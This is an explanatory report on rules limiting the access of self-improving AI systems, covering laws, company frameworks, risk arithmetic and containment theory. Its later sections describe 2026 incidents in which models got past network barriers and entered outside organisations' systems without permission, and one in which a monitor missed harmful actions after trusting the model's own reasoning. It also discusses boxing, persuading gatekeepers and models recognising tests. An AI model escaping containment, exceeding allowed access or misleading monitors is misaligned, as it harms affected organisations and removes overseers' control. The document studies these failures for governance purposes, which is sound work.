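The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but does not ban self-improvement. It instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Examples in the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. These risks are close to those the red lines address, but the Act does not require developers to reduce them by withholding access.

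The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible causes. It also tells signatories to consider what a model has access to, including tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure.

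No other law or official code discussed here connects self-improvement with access as explicitly as the Code does. The Code also covers code execution, since its security measures include sandboxes that isolate the code a model runs, partly to keep models from copying themselves elsewhere. But signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. They may also continue to develop and use a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Access is one of the factors they weigh in that judgement, whereas a red line would prohibit certain kinds of access regardless of other factors.

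The European Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether the Act covers research inside a company is less certain. One provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts developers' internal tests, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The opposing argument is that another provision obliges developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as from sale or use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

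It is even less clear whether the rules cover a self-improving component, because its developer might never sell it. The recitals suggest that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A model used only to build a commercial successor is arguably both internal and essential to a product. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems.

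California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is clearer about internal use. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models that get around oversight during internal use. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no limits on what models may be able to do or access.

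California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI included its ban on live internet access during training in its SB 53 framework, breaking the ban could violate the law as well as company policy. OpenAI could still amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The penalty would also be small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though the publicity might matter more.

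In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with both the Californian law and the EU Code. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a lower threshold than the one in the company's Preparedness Framework. It divides loss of control into three tiers. At the second tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several forms of detection. At the third, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, can operate alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control.

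These tiers again describe ability. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases" that involve getting around oversight. A self-improving component that stayed inside the company and obeyed its monitors might receive little scrutiny under the document, however much access it had.

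China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, includes loss of control among the risks of advanced AI, with concerns such as systems acquiring outside resources or copying themselves. It recommends that people keep ultimate control and make the decisions at critical points. The framework is non-binding and does not list what a self-improving system may not access. Chinese regulators could later turn parts of it into binding standards.

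### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

In the United States, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not imply a rule specifically about self-improving systems. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

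The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. During that month they can examine how a company works, but the Accord sets no common minimum to test it against. The content of the standards is important because "internal controls" could include a rule that no model may have live internet access while it works on its successor, or could mean only that a company must keep records and name a responsible manager.

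The British proposal addresses self-improvement more directly. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world may be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

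The word "always" makes human control sound like a red line, but control is an outcome, and a further agreement would have to specify what governments must withhold from AI systems to secure it. Two countries could both endorse human control while only one let self-improving systems run power stations under supervision. The independent checks may prove more useful, because inspectors need something specific to examine, and a list of connections is easier to verify than control in general. The Compact is still a proposal with no agreed text, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

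### Which rule comes closest

OpenAI's offline training rule comes closest to one of the three bans. It withholds a kind of access, applies to research and does not depend on a model's test scores, but it is temporary and does not cover finished models that help to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to singling out self-improvement, although it withholds a task rather than access. Combining the two ideas and removing the time limit would be close to a red line on network access, because a model could then work on a successor only while offline.

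Nothing comparable exists for physical control or code execution. For physical control, the closest thing to a prohibition is still the American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, which covers a single decision and has no means of enforcement. For code execution, the closest is the sandboxing measure in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may replace with an alternative.

| Rule | What it governs | Fixed or conditional | Internal research | Who enforces it |
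|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ability | Conditional | Covered, most strictly at Critical | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's offline training rule | Network access | Conditional, until better safeguards exist | Training and evaluation, but not employees' use of finished models | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Ability and its effect on research | Conditional | Covered for large-scale internal deployment | Google DeepMind |
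| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Ability, plus access in the sabotage threshold | Conditional | Covered | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use for capabilities research | Fixed period, as an experiment | Covered | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | Ability | Conditional | Covered during development | Microsoft |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk, with ability and access as sources of it | Conditional for systemic risks | Disputed | European Commission |
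| California's SB 53 | Publication of a framework and compliance with it | Fixed duties, but companies write the framework | Covered by risk summaries | California's attorney general |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Risks of ability and use | Guidance | Only in general terms | Nobody, unless regulators adopt it in binding rules |
| White House Accord | Safety teams, audits and internal controls | Fixed deadlines, with standards still to come | Depends on the standards | Nobody by law; company-hired auditors check |
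| Manchester Compact | Human control in general | Proposal | Undecided | Nobody yet |

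## Whether the lines should be absolute or conditional

An absolute rule refuses access whatever the evidence, while a conditional rule grants or withdraws access when stated evidence appears or a system crosses a stated threshold. For example, OpenAI plans to keep its models offline during training until better safeguards exist, which is a conditional rule. Nearly all the rules that developers and governments have adopted are conditional, so anyone who wants an absolute rule has to argue for it.

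The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-improving component with physical control, network access or unrestricted code execution could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Tests cannot reliably show that such a component is safe to connect.
3. A simple rule resists pressure better than case-by-case judgement does.
4. People should therefore refuse the access permanently instead of assessing each system.

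### Harm that nobody can undo

Copying is the clearest example of irreversible harm. If a component puts a copy of itself on someone else's computer, the developer can't stop that copy by shutting down its own machines. A developer can always connect an offline component later, but may not be able to undo the effects of connecting it.

Most mishaps are much less serious than an irreversible disaster. A laboratory can clean up spilled samples, and a company can apologise for a form that its model should not have submitted. If any chance of an irreversible disaster justified a ban, people would also have to ban sandboxed execution, because sandboxes can fail, and that would end self-improvement.

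A supporter of "never" can reply that the argument does not depend on such an extreme principle. The possible loss only has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the benefit of the access, and whether it is depends on the kind of access. A robot arm in a locked laboratory can do little lasting damage, whereas a component that controls its own power supply could prevent the shutdown that makes other mistakes recoverable.

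But the point about timing supports "not yet" better than "never". Waiting is valuable because people may learn something that would justify connecting the component later, and a rule that no evidence can change loses this advantage. To justify "never", supporters have to show that tests will stay inadequate or that people will relax a conditional rule under pressure.

### What a test can show

Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. One difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and OpenAI now tells its training teams to look out for this. Another is that a test result applies to the version tested, while a self-improving component keeps producing new versions.

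Safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under particular conditions outside that boundary. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that anyone knows how to apply this method to advanced AI. For a self-improving component, the boundary would have to include successors that do not exist yet. If the component is on the open internet, the conditions outside the boundary could be almost anything.

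One objection is that a test only has to make the remaining risk small compared with the benefit. No industry has perfect tests, and people still board aeroplanes. Whether a test can reduce the risk enough is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### A worked calculation

Whether a red line should be absolute or conditional depends on figures like those in this invented example. Suppose a developer wants to connect self-improving components to the internet, and 5% of them are unsafe. A test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

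Of 1,000 components, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The test catches 40 of the unsafe ones and misses 10. It fails 95 of the safe ones and passes 855. So 865 components pass, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, are unsafe.

Now suppose that connecting a safe component brings a benefit B, connecting an unsafe one brings an average loss L, and refusing access brings neither. Connecting all the components that pass is worthwhile only if 855 × B is greater than 10 × L, so L has to be less than 85.5 times B. In general, if p is the share of components that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe ones that the test catches, and f the share of safe ones that it wrongly fails, access is worth granting only if

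L / B < (1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(1 − c))

The table keeps p at 5% and, where there is a test, f at 10%.

| Share of unsafe components the test catches | Chance that a connected component is unsafe | Break-even loss, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 19 |
| 50% | 2.8% | 34.2 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 85.5 |
| 95% | 0.3% | 342 |
| 99% | 0.06% | 1,710 |

If the test missed half as many unsafe components, the loss worth risking would double. Wrongly failing safe components matters much less. Even if the 80% test passed every safe component, the break-even multiple would rise only from 85.5 to 95.

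OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in losses as severe harm. If an unsafe component would cost $200 billion on average, the 80% test justifies a connection only if the benefit exceeds about $2.3 billion. The benefit is what live access adds over the best offline alternative, such as a stored copy of the web, and it may be fairly small.

Three things make the calculation less favourable to access than it looks. The first is that components may recognise the test. If half the unsafe ones do, and always pass, an 80% test really catches only 40%, and the break-even multiple falls to 28.5. The share of unsafe components is also a guess. If it is 20% instead of 5%, the multiple falls to 18, about where it would be at 5% with no test at all. And a self-improving component does not go through the test just once. If 50 successive versions each pass with an independent 1.2% chance of being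 unsafe, the chance that at least one unsafe version gets access is about 44%. (Successors resemble their parents, so the chances would not really be independent.)

Adding a second 80% test raises the multiple to about 385 if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, but it doesn't improve safety if both miss the same cases.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a much stricter standard, which requires the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to stay below one in ten million. If only one in a hundred connected unsafe components would cause such an event within a year, the risk from a component that had passed the 80% test would still be more than a thousand times the limit. No behavioural test in the table comes close to meeting this standard, so a developer would have to rely mainly on barriers that hold even if the component is unsafe.

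The calculation therefore supports refusing access while tests are weak and the possible loss is enormous, but it doesn't support refusing access forever, because for any finite loss some test would be good enough to justify the connection. Someone who thinks the loss could include human extinction will set L so high that no realistic test is good enough, and a conditional line will then have the same effect in practice as an absolute one.

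### Why a simple rule might resist pressure

Deciding case by case whether to connect a component biases a manager toward approval, because the benefit to a waiting project is concrete while the danger is a small probability of something that has never happened. Each approval also makes the next request seem more normal. An absolute ban removes the decision, and a junior engineer can recognise a violation without being an expert on AI risk.

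Westover (2026) makes a related complaint about judgement in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that reviewers have no sound method for deciding whether a dangerous model is safe and face heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve models they should have stopped, leaving companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

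However, a company under pressure can also delete an absolute rule it wrote. The best reply is that outsiders can see a published rule being deleted and object, whereas a series of lenient decisions gives them no single event to object to. On this view, a simple rule makes backing down more embarrassing but still possible.

### Two companies' own rules

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

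Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. One reason it gave, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that the industry consensus it had hoped for on the risks never formed. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic said it was keeping what had worked in the policy and adding measures for transparency and accountability.

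A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The metaphor supports absolute lines at least as well. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that once he heard the Sirens, he would want to steer towards them and his judgement would be worthless.

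In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the change broke the company's commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

OpenAI instead wrote an exception into its rules beforehand. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective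 than the other developer.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors. But if every careful company had the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company. A red line with this clause would not be a red line, because a company could cross it once a competitor had.

Both cases count against the claim that writing a rule down protects it. Anthropic rewrote its rule, and OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its own. Neither company had misjudged a borderline system. The cases are weaker evidence on whether an absolute rule would have lasted longer, because both rules were conditional. Anthropic's was also very expensive to keep, since a pause in training would have halted its main business. A ban on giving self-improving components physical control would cost a developer far less, so executives would have less reason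 to drop it. Still, Anthropic's retreat was public and drew heavy criticism, roughly as supporters of simple rules would predict.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out the conditional view as a rule that if an AI model has a certain ability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if they are not ready. Karnofsky thought that even the best models of 2024 could not yet pose catastrophic risks, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. The commitments were meant to help companies and governments prepare for this without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

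People make an if-then commitment, like a red line, before they know which product it will delay. They can also agree on one despite different expectations about the future. Someone who expects dangerous self-improvement next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree on what should happen when it arrives. Under an absolute ban, the second person would have to accept decades of restrictions they see no reason for.

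A commitment for a self-improving component might allow it to go online until it can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary server software, and then require it to run without any outside connection. The weak point, as with OpenAI's thresholds, is measuring whether the component has that ability.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines what a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly so, and companies have not paused. Nobody had made the promise, so this is a thought experiment, but it illustrates how a threshold can seem alarming in advance and ordinary once a system has crossed it. That favors writing commitments early, though it also suggests that people will find reasons to reinterpret them.

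### Safety cases

An if-then commitment allows access until a model becomes dangerous enough to lose it. A safety case reverses this default. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, a system is assumed to be unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. This is a considerably better way to limit access, because not knowing whether a system is safe becomes a reason to deny it a connection.

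A safety case has four parts. Suppose the developers of the tuner, the component that improves a company's scheduling program, want version 12 to fetch software from one outside collection. The *scope* would specify that version, that collection and the monitor between them. The *objective* might be to keep the yearly probability of serious harm below some figure. The *argument* might be that the tuner can send almost nothing out, because every request has a fixed format and the collection accepts no uploads. The *evidence* would include a proof that the monitor rejects any request not in that format, and a record of skilled attackers failing to get past it.

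The strength of this argument is that it depends very little on the tuner's good behaviour, but it does not cover version 13. For that version, the developers would have to write a new case or show that the old one holds for anything version 12 could turn itself into. They could realistically show this only if the argument rests on the barriers alone.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply this approach to training, through the safety documentation they would require for each run. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and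 the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

Under the guidelines, if somebody discovers a problem after approval that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. The leader of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims.

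A single veto is enough to refuse, so refusal is easier than approval, which offsets some of the pressure Westover worries about. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also govern training, so, like OpenAI's offline rule, they don't cover finished models that help to build a successor.

History offers some support for safety cases over fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues write that industries such as energy and transport once relied on rules about product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage developers to assess the whole system. Red lines have the same weakness. The tuner's first rule, for example, did not cover the build service's connection.

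Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they can create false assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still described the debate about using them for frontier AI as "nascent".

Westover has two further objections. The first is that a developer who waits for a safety case to fail before stopping is like a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. The second is that companies would have an incentive not to run tests in which their models might misbehave. The first objection applies mainly to safety cases that developers write shortly before deployment, and OpenAI's requirement for documentation before training partly answers it. The second is harder to answer and is one reason why auditors should choose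 the tests.

### Limiting self-improvement instead

Some campaigners think that limits on access address the wrong problem. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that serious risk arises when a system has a goal that people did not intend, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Access bans affect only the surroundings. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio thought that without better alignment, some AIs would almost certainly become "smart enough to go through our defenses". An AI might not need to break a technical barrier, because it could persuade a person to act for it.

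AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Three organisations published it on 24 September, and 22 had signed it by 28 September. The signatories object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. Under their proposal, an independent authority would require developers to demonstrate safety, including for systems they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings.

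The Future of Life Institute, one of the signatories, repeated the demand four days later in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), its response to a joint appeal by heads of state. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He says the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has made the same request.

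Both demands contain the word "until", so even these campaigners are asking for a conditional rule. The condition is scientific progress rather than a test of one system, and neither text specifies what research would be enough. This makes the condition as open to dispute as OpenAI's "until better safeguards exist", though under the AI Safety Connect proposal an independent authority would judge whether it had been met.

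Unlike access bans, a limit on self-improvement addresses the growth in ability that could eventually let an AI defeat those bans. Its weakness is that it is hard to say where self-improvement begins. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an older forum post, proposes a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AIs without a person in the loop. Its author guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer, but concedes that someone could build a forbidden system by joining two permitted ones.

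A commenter on that post said that factories have used self-adjusting controllers, some with neural networks, since the mid-1990s. Their engineers allowed the feedback loop but limited how far and how fast it could change anything. This is much closer to an access limit than to a ban on self-improvement, and it seems to have worked well for simple controllers that nobody expects to get around their limits.

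Westover proposes rules that avoid some of the trouble with definitions. One would bar companies from using models less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026, for AI research. Governments could also cap the computing power companies use for AI research at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, these rules can be applied without measuring ability, though regulators or companies would still have to define AI research. They would work alongside access bans, since an old model that improves software offline is subject to both kinds of limit.

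### Lost benefits and rivals

Strict limits also have drawbacks, which some people consider reason enough to reject them. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and rejected any global scheme to control it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Westover wants much stricter limits than Trump does, but still lists delayed benefits and the chance that an adversary builds powerful AI first among the dangers of pausing for too long.

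In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a fatalism in the industry. If somebody is bound to build self-improving AI, an indefinite pause is impractical, and people can at most slow progress until the safeguards are ready. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would accept a slowdown if the others slowed down too, but gains by continuing whether or not they do. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the week the companies' leaders called for restraint.

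How much this argument counts against a red line depends on what the line forbids. Renouncing code execution would put a developer out of the race at once. Keeping self-improving components off the live internet is much less of a disadvantage, and denying them physical control is almost none today. But if rivals let such components run chip factories, an absolute ban on physical control could hold the developer back just when competition was fiercest.

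The size of the American lead matters too. Westover believes American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, and the real lead is larger because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If so, American companies could accept a modest handicap and stay ahead. But under a permanent rule, a lead of that size would eventually run out unless China adopted the rule as well.

Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, accepts that a developer can usually escape a local prohibition by moving. He concludes that prohibitions on the most dangerous development have to be international, with clear definitions and practical means of verification. He suggests building some of the limits into AI chips, such as allowing them to exchange data only with chips on an approved list. Brakel similarly wants governments to invest in verification hardware that could make a deal between the United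 States and China possible. Neither country would then have to trust the other's promises about its networks, at least for machines that used such chips.

OpenAI has proposed a conditional rule for all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. This would ease the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that stopped at a threshold would know that its rivals had to stop there too. OpenAI has not yet proposed a first threshold or the requirements for passing it.

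## Whether prohibitions hold as systems grow more capable

Even a prohibition that every developer adopted could fail in three ways. A system could get past the barriers that enforce the ban, it could persuade people to lift the ban, or people could lift it on their own because the access is useful. Greater capability increases all three risks, because a more capable system is better at finding flaws in the barriers, more persuasive, and more useful to anyone who gives it access.

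### Getting past the barriers

Access restrictions on AI models failed in several incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models used the internet and contacted one another, although OpenAI had barred both, and reached parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access that its training environment was meant to block. Claude models that Anthropic had intended to keep offline during tests reached the internet and entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed that its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

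Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs that found three incidents involving six runs. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

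Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer that does hundreds of thousands of such runs should expect several cases. The rate does not apply to ordinary work, because these tests instructed the model to attack a target. The count also depends on how well people search for cases, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

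The incidents differ in what failed.

| Incident | Internet access that people intended | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | None | Barriers that the models got past |
| OpenAI, September | None | A barrier with a fault in it |
| Anthropic, four incidents | None | People had left a connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI models at Irregular, an outside testing company | None | People had left a connection open by mistake |
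| Claude at the UK AI Security Institute | Live access | The model's behaviour, since nobody had banned access |

Anthropic's four incidents are not evidence of whether Claude could defeat a working barrier, because it never faced one. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. OpenAI reported the same kind of mistake in tests of its own models at Irregular. In the British test, which Anthropic describes separately, Claude took unauthorised actions on an internet connection that the testers had deliberately provided. All of these cases support the rule against network access, since the harm depended on a connection that the rule would have removed. They also cast doubt on developers' ability to tell whether they are following the rule.

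OpenAI's July incident is more worrying because its models overcame real barriers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after the incident, isolated computing environments alone no longer seemed enough to contain highly capable models. OpenAI has since added more layers of protection but concedes that they cannot guarantee containment of a more capable model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

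Some of the failure was organisational, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what the earlier access meant. The company made repairs and restarted the tests, and within days the models were online again. The tests also gave the models strong reasons to try to get past the barriers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another came from those 198. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for giving up, might have weakened those reasons, which better barriers would not have done.

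How often models try to escape matters as much as how capable they are of escaping. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one scenario, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Models can therefore become more capable and more restrained at the same time, but 30% is far too high to rely on restraint alone. The newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet.

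None of this shows what a much more capable system could do. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that an expert panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned that preventing a critical incident now offers no assurance of controlling more capable systems later.

### A theorem about predicting harm

Some writers think mathematics has already settled whether prohibitions hold as systems grow more capable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no program can decide in every case whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.

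The proof starts by assuming that such a program exists. Call it Harm(R, D), where R is the program under examination and D is its input. Now take any program T with an input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation.
2. If T finishes, it runs a procedure that harms people.

Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm only if T finishes. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. The halting problem also underlies Harrison and colleagues' theorem about permissions.

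The theorem is correct, but it is about predicting harm, which a ban on access does not require. A machine with no network connection cannot send a message, whether its program is harmless or malicious. The first step of the proof itself assumes that a program cut off from the world harms nobody.

The result also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A red line doesn't have to permit every harmless action. It can block a thousand harmless connections to prevent one harmful one, and a rule that blocks every connection doesn't require predicting which ones are harmful.

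The theorem is also about all possible programs taken together, so engineers can still prove useful facts about particular ones, including small reference monitors. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligent machine under those restrictions could not help with epidemics or climate change. This is a good argument against relying on verification of the AI itself, but it has less force against verifying only the barrier, which can stay simple however complicated the AI becomes.

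The theorem matters more for what people take out of the sandbox, because someone has to decide whether a new program or successor is safe to use, and no general method can determine this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation is possible, but object that it would sacrifice the AI's benefits.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, adds a problem specific to self-improvement. An AI that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good would have to prove that a more powerful successor's reasoning is reliable before building it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, and Haider argues that vouching for a stronger system runs into the same obstacle. This is a reason not to let a component certify its successor, but it does not stop people from verifying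 a barrier that stays the same while the successors change.

Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Haider argues that this is impossible and recommends imperfect limits that reduce the risk. A ban on physical control or network access is one such limit.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

Even a perfect barrier fails if somebody opens it. Much of the early debate about "boxing", which means confining an AI and letting it communicate only with a few people, was about whether the AI could get those people to release it.

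Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used a bet to test whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to let it out. He played the AI in a private online chat, and the person playing the gatekeeper let him out despite losing $20 by doing so. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that he did not cheat by offering to pay the gatekeeper more than the stake. Because the chat was private, nobody else can study what worked, and an engineer whose career was at stake might hold out longer than a player risking $20. The bet mainly shows that people can overestimate their ability to resist persuasion.

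In 2012 the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Its answers can change what people do, so it can affect the world even if every other kind of action is banned.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat persuasion as one of several engineering problems. They distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, the last of which limits the system to messages too simple to carry a manipulative argument. They also want developers to work out how an AI might get messages to untrained staff, and to warn people nearby about actions whose danger is not obvious.

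Heavy containment suits a system that answers yes or no, but it works poorly for a self-improving component, which has to output a program or a new set of weights. Either is far too large to fit in a yes-or-no answer.

A broader argument in the supplement applies even if the AI is not a brilliant manipulator. Suppose an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to do many things she does not understand, and so becomes the AI's "arms and legs". The supplement argues that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that using it removes the safety by letting it affect the world.

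Safety and usefulness are less opposed than this argument suggests, because people can check some results without trusting or fully understanding the system that produced them. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was readable code, and a proof checker will reject a bad proof from any source. The argument is much stronger for a successor system, because nobody can read its weights and tests may miss a dangerous tendency. If a developer keeps a component offline but connects its successor, relying on the component's own report, the component gains an indirect way to act outside its confinement.

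The 2026 incidents include a mild real-world version of this problem. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company had relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

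One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a similar mistake. It checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. In a later test, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Claude probably wasn't trying to persuade the monitor, since Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. But a reviewer who relies on a system's explanation of its own conduct can reach the wrong conclusion even when no one intends to mislead them. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

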